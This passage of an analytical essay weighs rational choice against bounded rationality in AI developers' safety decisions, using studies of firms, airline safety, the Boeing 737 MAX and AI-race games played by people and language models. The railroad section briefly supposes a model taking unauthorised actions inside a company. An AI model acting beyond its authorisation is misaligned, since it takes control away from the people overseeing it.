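| The initial chance of a flaw is 64% | 6 | 6 |

As the last row shows, longer testing of a more dangerous model fits both accounts if "more dangerous" means more likely to be flawed, so in that case it is not evidence for rational choice over the other account. The accounts predict different behaviour when the harm from each flaw changes but the target doesn't, and when a rival catches up and the developer stands to lose more by delaying. Testing time distinguishes the accounts better than a yes-or-no decision such as whether to release, because even a perfect maximiser changes a yes-or-no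 decision abruptly at some threshold.

Such tests are feasible. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2022) derives predictions that contradict maximisation and confirms them in hundreds of millions of chess moves by experienced players. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets the difficulty of acquiring information depend on something researchers can observe, so they don't have to choose its value to fit the result.

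The two accounts also predict different responses to news about a rival. Suppose a developer is 75% sure that its rival will be Careful, and a leaked memo lowers this to 60%. On the rational-choice account, the developer switches to Fast because its confidence is now below the two-thirds threshold. A satisficer with a target of 3 that is still getting 4 stays with Careful. For this test, the memo has to reveal the rival's intentions rather than its results, because on Cyert and March's account a rival's results can also change a firm's target. The news also has to take the developer's confidence below the threshold, since a fall from 95% to 75% would change nothing on either account. A failed safety test is less useful for telling the accounts apart, because it could give both kinds of developer a reason to change, as a shortfall for a satisficer and as new evidence for a maximiser.

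Stopping at the pass mark does not by itself show that a developer is satisficing, because a maximiser will also stop there if regulators or customers reward a pass and ignore the margin. Stronger evidence would be a developer that gains nothing from outsiders by passing and still stops there without looking for a cheap improvement it could easily have found.

Copying is also consistent with both accounts. Stigler described buyers who compare prices with each other as pooling their searches, which he called a cheaper and less reliable form of search. A developer that copies a better-informed rival may be doing the same. Copying is harder to defend when a developer adopts testing by outsiders without the secure site that makes it safe, or adopts a practice whose purpose doesn't apply to it. A developer that models its rivals would sometimes do the opposite of what they do, or adopt a practice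 that none of them has because it expects them to respond.

Greater transparency could make developers more or less careful under either account, so researchers can better distinguish the accounts by which information has the effect. Verified evidence of a rival's goals should change a maximiser's beliefs even if the rival's practices and results stay the same. A satisficer would hardly react to that evidence, but a table of every developer's safety scores could raise or lower its target, even if the scores contained no information about goals. Under rational inattention, a short, clear report should also affect a developer's choices more than a long one with the same contents. But clear reports also make copying easier, so researchers would still need to know whether the developer was responding to its rival's goals or to its rival's practices.

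| Question | Counts for rational choice | Counts for bounded rationality | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a change in safety practice? | Important news of a rival's intentions, with everyone's results unchanged | Only a shortfall against the developer's own target, while important news of intentions has no effect | Tighter safeguards after the developer's own model fails a test |
| Does the size of the risk matter? | Testing lengthens as the possible harm grows, with the target unchanged | Testing ends at the same target however great the harm | A model more likely to be flawed gets more testing |
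| Does the developer stop at the pass mark? | It continues while further improvement is worth the cost | It stops just above the mark and overlooks an easily found, cheap improvement | Results cluster just above a mark that outsiders reward |
| Does it model rivals' reactions or copy their practices? | It picks a practice for the response it expects, and reconsiders if rivals can no longer respond | It copies what it can see, even where the reason for the practice doesn't apply | It copies a rival that knows more |
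| What does greater transparency do? | Verified evidence of a rival's goals changes its practice | Published practices or scores change its own, whatever they reveal about goals | Developers' practices become more alike |

No single observation in the table is decisive. A developer might miss an important memo, for example, or have private reasons to think a rival's practice suits it. A consistent pattern across several rows would be more convincing, especially if someone had predicted it before seeing the decisions.

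### Firms that do both

A developer may set targets by rule but revise them strategically. Suppose it tests every model until the chance of a serious flaw is down to 1%, and its executives review that target once a year. If a rival catches up in March and doubles the cost of delay, the developer still tests each model for four weeks. At the next review, the executives raise the acceptable chance to 2%, and testing falls to three weeks. A firm that recalculated for every model would have made that cut as soon as the rival caught up. The developer would look like a satisficer to someone who studied only its releases and a maximiser to someone who studied only its policy revisions. To classify it correctly, an observer needs to know when the target moved and what had happened just before.

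The opposite mixture is also possible, with bounded rationality explaining when a developer acts and rational choice explaining what it does. For example, a developer may ignore its rivals until something goes wrong, then hire analysts to work out how each of them would react to every possible fix.

A developer might even follow a rigid rule for strategic reasons, to make itself predictable to rivals. It would then look like a satisficer, because it would refuse to release a model that narrowly failed the rule's standard, even when an exception seemed worthwhile. But such a developer has reason to publish both the rule and its test results. If it secretly applies an equally rigid rule to models it uses only in-house, it must have some other reason.

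## Evidence from other industries

Companies in other industries have been predicting their rivals' plans for far longer than AI developers have, and researchers have studied how well they do it. Some studies ask managers what they considered before a decision. Others infer from a firm's decisions the beliefs that would justify them, which requires a model of people who do some, but limited, reasoning about their rivals.

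### Thinking a few steps ahead

Suppose a town can support one new telephone company. A firm that enters alone gains 2, but if two firms enter, each loses 3. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 firm ignores its rival and enters because the town looks profitable. Each firm above level 0 assumes that its rival is exactly one level below it. A level-1 firm therefore expects its rival to enter, so it stays out. A level-2 firm expects its rival to stay out, so it enters.

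*Cognitive hierarchy* models, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced in 2004, let each player allow for a mixture of all the levels below its own. The share of players at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution,

$$\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. A player knows the relative sizes of the lower levels but assumes that nobody thinks as far ahead as it does. If $\tau$ is 2.59, a level-2 firm gives its rival a 28% chance of being at level 0 and a 72% chance of being at level 1. It expects to gain $0.72 \times 2 - 0.28 \times 3 = 0.6$ by entering, so it enters. A level-3 firm thinks its rival will enter 63% of the time, so it stays out.

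In the running example, every conditional developer with the original payoffs does whatever a level-0 developer does. If the level-0 developer keeps its safety practice, a level-1 developer expects a Careful rival and is Careful too, and so are developers at every higher level. By the same reasoning, they are all Fast if the level-0 developer is Fast.

How far ahead firms think matters more when the payoff from being Fast alone differs between firms. In the earlier example where a quarter of firms were committed racers, fear spread until no firm was Careful. Suppose instead that firms think 2.59 steps ahead on average, and that level-0 conditional developers stay Careful. Then 58% of level-1 firms, 46% of level-2 firms and 33% of level-3 firms are Careful. Across all levels, about 40% of firms are Careful, because most don't think far enough ahead to reach the point where no firm is. This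 makes it useful to know how far ahead real managers look.

### What managers say they considered

Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2003), in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, studied whether managers try to predict how rivals will react to their moves. Business students who didn't know the study's purpose interviewed 101 managers who had recently changed a price or launched a product. The students asked what the managers had considered at the time, and what they would ask themselves if they were making a similar move today. In a second study, 47 executives playing a business simulation called Markstrat listed what they would consider in three decisions.

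| Decision | Mentioned competitors at all | Mentioned competitors' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Past product launch | 66% | 2% |
| Past price change | 74% | 5% |
| Similar launch today | 55% | 5% |
| Similar price change today | 62% | 18% |
| Simulation: which market to enter | 81% | 4% |
| Simulation: whether to advertise more | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation: whether to cut a price | 95% | 17% |

Most managers thought about competitors, but mainly about what those competitors had already done. Yet the managers in the first study named more than three serious competitors on average, and 44% said that rivals in their market reacted swiftly. In the simulation, each team's results depended on the other teams' moves.

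The figures count only what managers mentioned without prompting, so they may leave out reactions that managers anticipated but didn't list. Montgomery and colleagues showed the combined results to 96 other experienced managers, including specialists in gathering intelligence on competitors. On average, these managers rated the plausibility of the results at 7.3 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Their explanations are relevant to the dispute between the two accounts. Under rational inattention, a manager ignores rivals' reactions when learning about them isn't worth the effort. Only about one in eight of the 96 said competitors were hard to analyse, and about as many said information was hard to get. Far more thought there was little to gain. Nearly 90% said internal matters such as costs and capacity were more important, and 58% said nobody could resolve the uncertainty about competitors. In 81%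 of the answers, people mentioned company culture, including pressure for short-term returns and the need to justify decisions to colleagues. Only two people suggested that the firms had little effect on one another.

Managers can rationally ignore a rival's likely reaction when they cannot forecast it reliably, because the forecast would waste their time. Montgomery and colleagues grant that ignoring reactions may sometimes be the best policy, and they cite two studies in which the most common response to a competitor's move was no response. But a manager who leaves out a rival's reaction because colleagues would challenge the forecast is protecting herself, and the company may suffer for it.

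Some evidence suggests that inattention does harm. Montgomery and Clark, in *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, asked teams in an earlier version of the simulation to report when they were reacting to a competitor and when they thought a competitor had reacted to them. The teams missed 79% of the reactions, and missing them lowered their performance. Seeing reactions that weren't there had no effect on performance. That last result may not hold for AI developers in an assurance game, where a developer that wrongly thinks its rival has become Fast will become Fast itself.

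The managers said they paid more attention to competitors' reactions when setting prices because those reactions come quickly, are easy to see and have an obvious effect. A rival's response to longer safety testing has none of these qualities, so AI developers may think about it even less than these managers thought about responses to a new product. But a frontier developer has only a few serious rivals and much more at stake in each decision, which could make thinking about their responses seem worthwhile.

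### Telephone companies choosing where to compete

Managers may not act the way they say they do. Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, inferred strategic thinking from companies' decisions in an industry that was then as new as frontier AI is now. A 1996 law opened local telephone service in the United States to competition, and large-scale entry began in 1998. Goldfarb and Xiao studied 96 companies that could have entered 234 medium-sized cities. A typical city had 25 potential entrants, and about two entered.

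Companies that ignored the competition would all have gone to the most attractive cities, while those that thought further ahead would have avoided cities where they expected many competitors. Goldfarb and Xiao fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to these choices and let $\tau$ depend on the characteristics of each company and its chief executive. Their average estimate for 1998 was 2.59, the figure used in the examples above. At that value, 7.5% of companies ignore their competitors, 19% think one step ahead, 25% think two steps ahead, 22% think three, and the rest think four or more.

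Executives with more experience thought further ahead. Having five years of experience in the industry instead of one was associated with a 26% higher $\tau$. Among executives with little experience, a degree in economics or business was associated with a $\tau$ about 40% higher, but the degree made much less difference among experienced executives. Older companies also had a higher estimated $\tau$. Subsidiaries of larger communications companies had a lower one, perhaps because the parent company would cover their losses or rewarded them for growing fast.

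After a wave of failures, fewer than half of the companies operating in 1998 were still in business in 2002. Companies with higher estimates were more likely to have survived, and among the survivors, those with higher estimates had higher revenues. The average estimate for the whole industry rose to 4.35. This supports Friedman's argument that competition weeds out poor decision-makers. However, by 2002 companies could also see which cities their rivals had chosen, so they may have avoided crowded cities without having to predict what their rivals would do.

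The estimates depend on the strong assumption that experience and education helped executives only to anticipate competitors. If experienced executives were also better at running telephone companies, rivals might have kept away from their cities, and this effect would appear in the estimates as foresight. Goldfarb and Xiao found that executives' backgrounds did not predict survival once they accounted for which cities a company had entered, which makes a difference in management skill less likely. They acknowledge that they could not test their model directly against one in which every company played an equilibrium strategy, and that well-connected executives may have had inside information rather than better foresight.

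The result is encouraging about AI developers' competence but not necessarily about their safety. Telephone companies did better by entering markets their rivals did not, so deeper strategic thinking helped them avoid costly competition. But among AI developers, deeper strategic thinking can make more of them fear rivals who are committed to racing. If a shakeout left only the most strategic developers, the industry could become more dangerous.

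### Electricity companies that didn't learn

An economist who sees only a company's prices can't usually tell whether it reasoned badly or had high costs. Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019), in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, avoided this problem by studying the Texas electricity market, where they could measure each company's costs as well as its bids. The grid operator matched supply to demand through hourly auctions, in which companies stated how much more or less electricity they would produce at each price. The researchers calculated each company's most profitable bid, given the others' bids, and compared it with its actual bid. They used 99 auctions from August 2002 to January 2003 and modelled 12 companies in detail.

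Many companies set their prices too high to make sales. In one auction, a small company had nearly 400 megawatts of spare capacity and offered only 35, at high prices. Reliant, one of the largest companies, was the only one to earn more than half of the extra profit available from bidding well. For each of the others, the best bids would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out of the auctions except to meet existing contracts. Hortaçsu and colleagues judged this enough to pay for a trading operation.

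The companies had ample opportunity to learn. By the start of the period studied, they had bid in 8,760 hourly auctions over a year. They knew their own costs and had good information about their rivals' costs. A simple rule based on recent public bids would have raised their profits. Yet they offered about the same amount of capacity in the second year as in the first. Competition did not quickly remove the poor bidders either, since only one of the companies had changed hands by 2005.

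This counts against the view that firms act as if they had calculated the best response, because electricity bidding came close to meeting Conlisk's conditions for learning by practice. AI developers are far from meeting those conditions.

Hortaçsu and colleagues used a cognitive hierarchy model to explain the differences between companies. In the model, level-0 bidders offered only what their contracts required. Size was the best predictor of how far ahead a company thought, though managers' education also mattered. In slides about the study, they contrasted a large company, whose trader had spent years in energy trading, with a municipal utility, whose trader had spent most of a long career operating the power system. A large company gains more from each improvement in its bids, which may be why it hires specialists.

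Hortaçsu and colleagues also tested the model on a two-month outage at a nuclear plant, which gave the remaining companies more power to raise prices. Companies that the model rated as more strategic adjusted their bids, while the less strategic ones did not. When the researchers re-estimated the model without the outage data, it predicted profits during those months better than a model in which every company gave its best response.

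The economist Pakes (2017), who discussed an early version of the study, noted that it had to rely on detailed assumptions that nobody had tested. One assumption is about how level-0 bidders behave, which every higher level depends on. The finding that most companies earned less than half of the available profit doesn't require that assumption, because it comes from comparing actual bids with the best ones.

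Poor strategic thinking harmed customers as well as shareholders in the Texas electricity market, because expensive plants ran while cheaper ones stood idle. When Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated the least strategic companies bidding as well as the median one, market efficiency improved by 9 to 16%. Raising the sophistication of the median companies helped less. In an AI race, better strategic thinking could instead do harm, since a company that understands its rivals better may see more clearly when it can win by testing less.

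### Airline profits and airline safety

The studies so far deal with prices and markets. For safety, airlines offer some of the best evidence because they keep detailed accounts and can hardly hide a crash. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She assumed that each flight has a small chance of an accident, so that an airline with $D$ thousand departures should expect

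$$D \, e^{X\beta}$$

accidents in a year. Here $X$ stands for the airline's circumstances, such as its profit in the previous year, its experience and the length of its flights, and $\beta$ for how strongly each one affects the risk.

An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This basic estimate just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This suggests that something about a lean year itself makes an airline less safe, and not just that good managers produce both high profits and safe flights.

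The effect was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, where each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 2 to 3% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose found a similar pattern in less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986. A one-point increase in margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. Incidents are a weaker measure than accidents because a safety-conscious airline may report more of them.

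Rose listed several possible reasons, and they fit rational choice well. An airline short of cash may be unable to borrow for maintenance or training. One close to bankruptcy may take more risks because its owners won't bear the full cost of a disaster. An airline may also neglect its reputation when it has less to gain from a good one. Regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, which would leave those airlines less room to cut back.

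A later study by the management scholar Peter Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, suggests a larger role for financial targets. According to BYU, his university, an accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's financial results differed from its goal, in either direction. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, and least safe when they were close to their target.

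Rose's evidence suggests that poor financial results make an airline less safe, while Madsen's suggests that very poor results make it safer. The two studies cover different periods, and Rose measured profit margins while Madsen measured profit against the airline's target. An airline that always makes a small profit and expects no more has a low margin but meets its target. Rose's model also assumed that risk rises or falls steadily with profit, so it could not have detected a pattern in which airlines were safer at both extremes.

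Madsen's pattern makes sense if managers pay attention to a target. A manager slightly short of a profit goal can reach it by postponing some maintenance or training. Those savings wouldn't close a huge shortfall, and a manager well above the goal doesn't need them. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety to meet a target. But his result could also fit rational choice if managers earned bonuses for meeting the goal, since a small saving would then be worth most to them when they were just below it.

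If the same thing happens in AI companies, a developer about to narrowly miss a revenue goal or launch date may be more likely to shorten its testing than one in serious trouble. Nobody could see this from a company's profits alone.

### Learning from accidents

The airline studies concern financial targets. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied safety targets in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), which covers the major American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was near its aspiration level, a target based on its own past results and those of its peers, the railroad learned mostly from its own experience. When the rate was far from that level, the railroad learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads' operations and accidents.

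This is close to what Cyert and March's account of search predicts. A rational firm might do the same if its own experience had clearly stopped being a good guide. But it would have less reason to ignore other railroads' crashes just because its own record was acceptable, since those crashes are informative either way.

AI developers can learn from one another's accidents only if they hear about them. Train wrecks are public, and investigators usually explain what caused them. But when a model takes unauthorised actions inside a company, the company decides what to disclose, so other developers might find little to learn from.

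### The Boeing 737 MAX

The development of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a rival's move can change safety decisions several years later. In December 2010, Boeing's competitor Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul A320 with new engines that would use about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft and 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched the re-engined 737 as the MAX the following month.

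In its final report of September 2020, the US House transport committee found that competition with Airbus's A320neo had put Boeing under great pressure to save time and money. One of Boeing's central goals was to let pilots of older 737s fly the 737 MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that pushed it down again. The software acted on the reading of a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Relying on one sensor was acceptable if a malfunction would be less than catastrophic, and Boeing classed it that way because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. Boeing kept that assumption even after one of its test pilots took more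 than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test, with a result he considered catastrophic.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, the same fault contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people, and authorities worldwide grounded the MAX.

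Rational choice explains the launch well. Boeing saw an important customer leaving and chose the response that would reach the market soonest. But problem-driven search explains the timing at least as well. Boeing had known about the A320neo for more than seven months but settled on a new version of an existing aircraft only when it was about to lose a large order.

The bounded account explains the safety decisions better. The software met the standard for the class of fault Boeing had assigned it, and the company stopped there, even though the aircraft had a second sensor. Boeing's eventual repair compared readings from both sensors. This resembles one of the signs of satisficing set out earlier, in which a firm meets the standard and overlooks an improvement it could easily have found.

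But the improvement might not have seemed cheap at the time. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, and simulator training would have triggered the Southwest discount. A company that cared mainly about those costs might have carefully calculated that it should keep quiet about the software. Boeing's treatment of the test pilot's result is harder to explain this way, because a company calculating its own interests should have given great weight to a fault that could destroy its best-selling aircraft. This is a single case and can't settle the matter, especially since investigators reconstructed it after two disasters and naturally paid most attention to the warnings that turned out to be right.

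Similarly, a rival's release could lead executives at an AI company to set a launch date, which would then limit what the safety team can recommend, even if nobody thinks about the rival again.

### How far the comparison goes

Even with almost a thousand accidents in her sample, Rose could not measure the effect of profits very precisely. AI developers have no comparable record. An airline that cuts maintenance too far will probably have more minor accidents before a disaster, and insurers, staff and passengers may notice, but an AI developer may get no such warning if it cuts its testing too far.

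Airlines also have to meet minimum standards, and the FAA inspects them, so the differences Rose and Madsen found are between airlines that a regulator had allowed to fly. AI developers set more of their own standards, which leaves them more room to respond to financial pressure. In this respect, even the largest developers may be more like Rose's small airlines than her large ones.

The finding that larger and more experienced companies think further ahead is also hard to apply to AI developers. Reliant's traders knew roughly what their competitors' electricity cost to produce, and everyone in the market wanted to make money. Frontier developers are large and can hire excellent analysts, so they might reason about rivals as well as those traders did, but they would have to infer whether a rival was a conditional developer or a committed racer.

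## Experiments with people and language models in AI race games

Field studies can rarely show what a company would have done if the danger had been greater. Experimenters can change the danger while keeping everything else the same. They also set the payoffs, so anyone can work out the best choice and compare it with what people did. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such an experiment with pairs of strangers recruited online.

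### A race between strangers

Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round, at the same time as their rival. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

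The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. For a player who had chosen Unsafe $n$ times in $T$ rounds, the chance of this was

$$p_{\max} \times \frac{n}{T},$$

where $p_{\max}$ was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had been Unsafe half the time in the 60% group thus faced a 30% risk. A loser faced none, however many Unsafe choices it had made.

Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main regressions cover 338 players and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round on. After each round, players could see their rival's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

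Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected more Safe choices in the 90% group than in the 60% group, and they expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

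### What a calculating player would do

Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and each player has only two strategies, always playing Safe or always playing Unsafe. Two Safe players each get half the prize and a point per round, for a total of 59 points. A Safe player with an Unsafe rival loses the race and gets $9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$ points. An Unsafe player gets, on average, $(1-p_{\max})(100 + 9 \times 2.4)$ points against a Safe rival and $(1-p_{\max})(50 + 9 \times 2)$ against an Unsafe one.

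| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Confidence in a Safe rival that makes Safe worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 | None is enough |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 | 68% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 3% |

The 60% race is an assurance game with almost the same threshold as the running example. A player should choose Safe only if they are more than about 68% confident that the rival will too. In the 90% race, about 3% confidence is enough. A player whose confidence lay between those two thresholds should therefore have chosen Unsafe in the 60% race and Safe in the 90% race. Players chose Safe about 44% of the time, so a player with realistic expectations would have been well inside that range.

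The sample was large enough to detect a big response. Based on how much players varied, the true gap between the two groups is unlikely to be more than about 7 percentage points in either direction. Because players were paired, that range should be a little wider, but it would still rule out the wholesale switch in the table.

The table leaves out the best strategies, so this result is weaker evidence against rational choice than it looks. Against a rival who is always Safe, a player can win by half a step by being Unsafe once and Safe afterwards. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this carries a 10% chance of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, far more than 59. Against a rival who is always Unsafe, a player in the 90% group does best to be Safe once and then Unsafe. The player stays half a step behind and can't win, so bears no risk and keeps 16.6 points, compared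 with 6.8 for matching the rival throughout. In the 60% group, a player would do better to be Unsafe in every round, which earns 27.2 points.

A calculating player who expected an Unsafe rival might therefore choose Unsafe nine times out of nine at 60% and eight times out of nine at 90%, so a group of such players at 60% would be hard to tell apart from a group at 90% by their totals. The experiment doesn't show whether the actual players expected Unsafe rivals, because it didn't measure their beliefs as probabilities and only asked them afterwards, in an open question, what they had expected.

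The result is also hard to explain with some versions of bounded rationality. The screen showed each player's accumulated risk, so a satisficer could have decided to keep it at 30% or less. That rule would allow Unsafe in half the rounds when the maximum risk is 60%, but in only a third when it is 90%. Players evidently didn't follow such a rule. The result fits better with players aiming for a certain number of points, because a setback could happen only after the last round, too late for anyone to learn from it. It also fits better with players copying their rivals, which requires no attention to the risk.

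More mundane explanations are also possible. Participants may not have thought hard about stakes of a few pounds, as rational inattention would predict. The maximum risk also exaggerates the difference between the groups, since a winner with an average share of Unsafe choices faced a risk of about 34% in the 60% group and 51% in the 90% group. The groups also played in different months and had different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group, which could hide a real effect if they played differently from the others, although the regressions showed no clear sign that they did.

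Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing these results. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, and the difference from each of the other groups was barely statistically significant. The differences were no longer significant in regressions that allowed for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. If the level of danger mattered at all, it mattered much less than it should have according to the calculation.

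### Reacting to the rival

After the results failed to support their registered predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. A player who had chosen Safe in the previous round, and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival's Unsafe choice. If both had chosen Unsafe, the estimate rises to 73%, though the extra increase is uncertain.

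The paper's title refers to a different pattern, which depends on what both players had just done. The sum of the coefficients is the change in the log-odds of an Unsafe choice for each step a player is ahead.

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.21 |

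After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being behind was the opposite. In a regression with a single effect of race position across all situations, that effect was close to zero. These data therefore don't support a general claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

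Some of these effects may be due to chance, because the search for them began after the planned tests had failed. The full regression contains seven terms for past choices, race position and their combinations. If none of them mattered and they were independent, there would be a 30% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% test. The effect of the rival's last choice would remain significant after a correction for seven tests, but the effect of race position after mutual Safe play (p = 0.048) would not.

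Even the stronger finding shrinks in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline. The coefficient for the rival's last choice falls from 0.607 to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Part of the original coefficient may reflect pairs in which both players chose Unsafe most of the time. The two researchers warn against reading this association as cause and effect. A cleaner test would pair each player with a computer that chose Unsafe at random moments.

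If the effect is real, both accounts could explain it. Players may be copying their rival's last move, or they may have calculated that a Safe company would lose too much by letting an Unsafe one pull ahead.

The link between falling behind and choosing Unsafe may also come partly from the rules. A player with no hope of catching up can't suffer a setback and earns an extra 1.4 points per round by being Unsafe, so it has a reason to be Unsafe even without fear. In contrast, a trailing AI developer's dangerous model can still cause a disaster. Players in the experiment also risked only their own earnings, whereas a developer's accident could hurt its rivals and the public.

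Experiments on patent races suggest that people don't always try harder when they are behind. In these games, players pay for progress towards an invention that only one of them can patent. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested a well-known theory of such races by Christopher Harris and John Vickers, and found little support for it overall. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly. In a newer experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players tried hardest when tied and least when behind.

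In a patent race, speed costs money, so a firm that falls behind can save money by giving up. In the AI race game, players got a bonus for speed. Real AI developers face a mix of the two, since buying more computing power is expensive but skipping a month of testing is not. A developer that falls behind might therefore cut its testing even if it can't afford any other way to speed up.

### An evolutionary benchmark

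To interpret the choices, Fernández Domingos and Han extended the imitation model from Han's earlier work on AI races. They added a fourth strategy to the original three (always Safe, always Unsafe, and starting Safe then copying the rival's last move). The new strategy starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

When success strongly attracts imitators, the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10% is always Unsafe, and about 99% of choices are predicted to be Unsafe. At 60%, it is the copier that starts Unsafe, with a predicted share of about 98%. At 90%, it is the copier that starts Safe, and the share falls to about 2%. These strategies are also the equilibria of the four-strategy game, so a theory that assumes players calculate perfectly would predict the same sharp drop in Unsafe choices between 60% and 90%. Always Safe is never an equilibrium because a rival can beat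 it with a single Unsafe choice.

The four strategies don't cover everything a clever player might do. At 90%, someone facing the copier that starts Safe could choose Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in the fifth, and Safe again afterwards. Because the race might end before the copier could respond, this gains about two points on average over choosing Safe throughout. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time, which is far more often than once per race.

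The model comes close to the players' behaviour only when imitation is almost random. In the best-fitting version, a player copies someone who earned 10 points more about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and tries a strategy at random 5% of the time. This version reproduces the small differences between the groups largely because payoffs have so little influence in it, so its fit is weak evidence that success and failure shaped what people did.

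### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven commercial language models through the same race, with the same model running both companies in each race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 56% for the human players.

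GPT-5.4-nano played quite differently from people, although it looks almost human by this measure. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from the previous choices, the gap between the companies, the maximum risk and the round number. The rival's last choice accounted for 48% of the program's predictive weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose choices the program could barely predict. When the researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, but more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none.

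How a player chooses between Safe and Unsafe matters for making a race safer. A player who alternates between the two and a player who copies its rival may both choose Unsafe half the time, but only the copier will switch to Safe because its rival does.

Claude Opus 5's choices came closest to matching the calculation in the payoff table, though this doesn't show that the model calculated anything. It chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was 90%. Its overall rate of 33% suggests that it rarely chose Unsafe at 60%. A player who was more than 68% confident that its rival would choose Safe would make the same choices, and a model playing against itself would be right to have that confidence.

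Pham and colleagues had good reason to be cautious about such interpretations. They gave a separate comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model that was not among the seven, and collected 685 answers. It recalled the rules 97% of the time and got every single-round payoff right. But it worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and an expected payoff only 17% of the time. When the researchers gave it a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, the rate at which it chose Unsafe went from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. A model can therefore play plausibly without understanding how the race unfolds. The seven commercial models may well understand it better, but the test didn't cover them.

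Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, a measured taste for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). A language model's caution in this game may reflect the prompt more than the game. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which studies conflict between simulated players, treats such experiments as useful for testing theoretical intuitions and generating hypotheses, but not as a replacement for experiments on people.

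### Coordinating without seeing the others

The players in the AI race saw exactly what their rival had done in every round, so most of their uncertainty was about the rival's next move. AI developers often can't see even their rivals' most recent move. The coordination experiment in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) is closer to the developers' situation in this respect, although it wasn't about AI.

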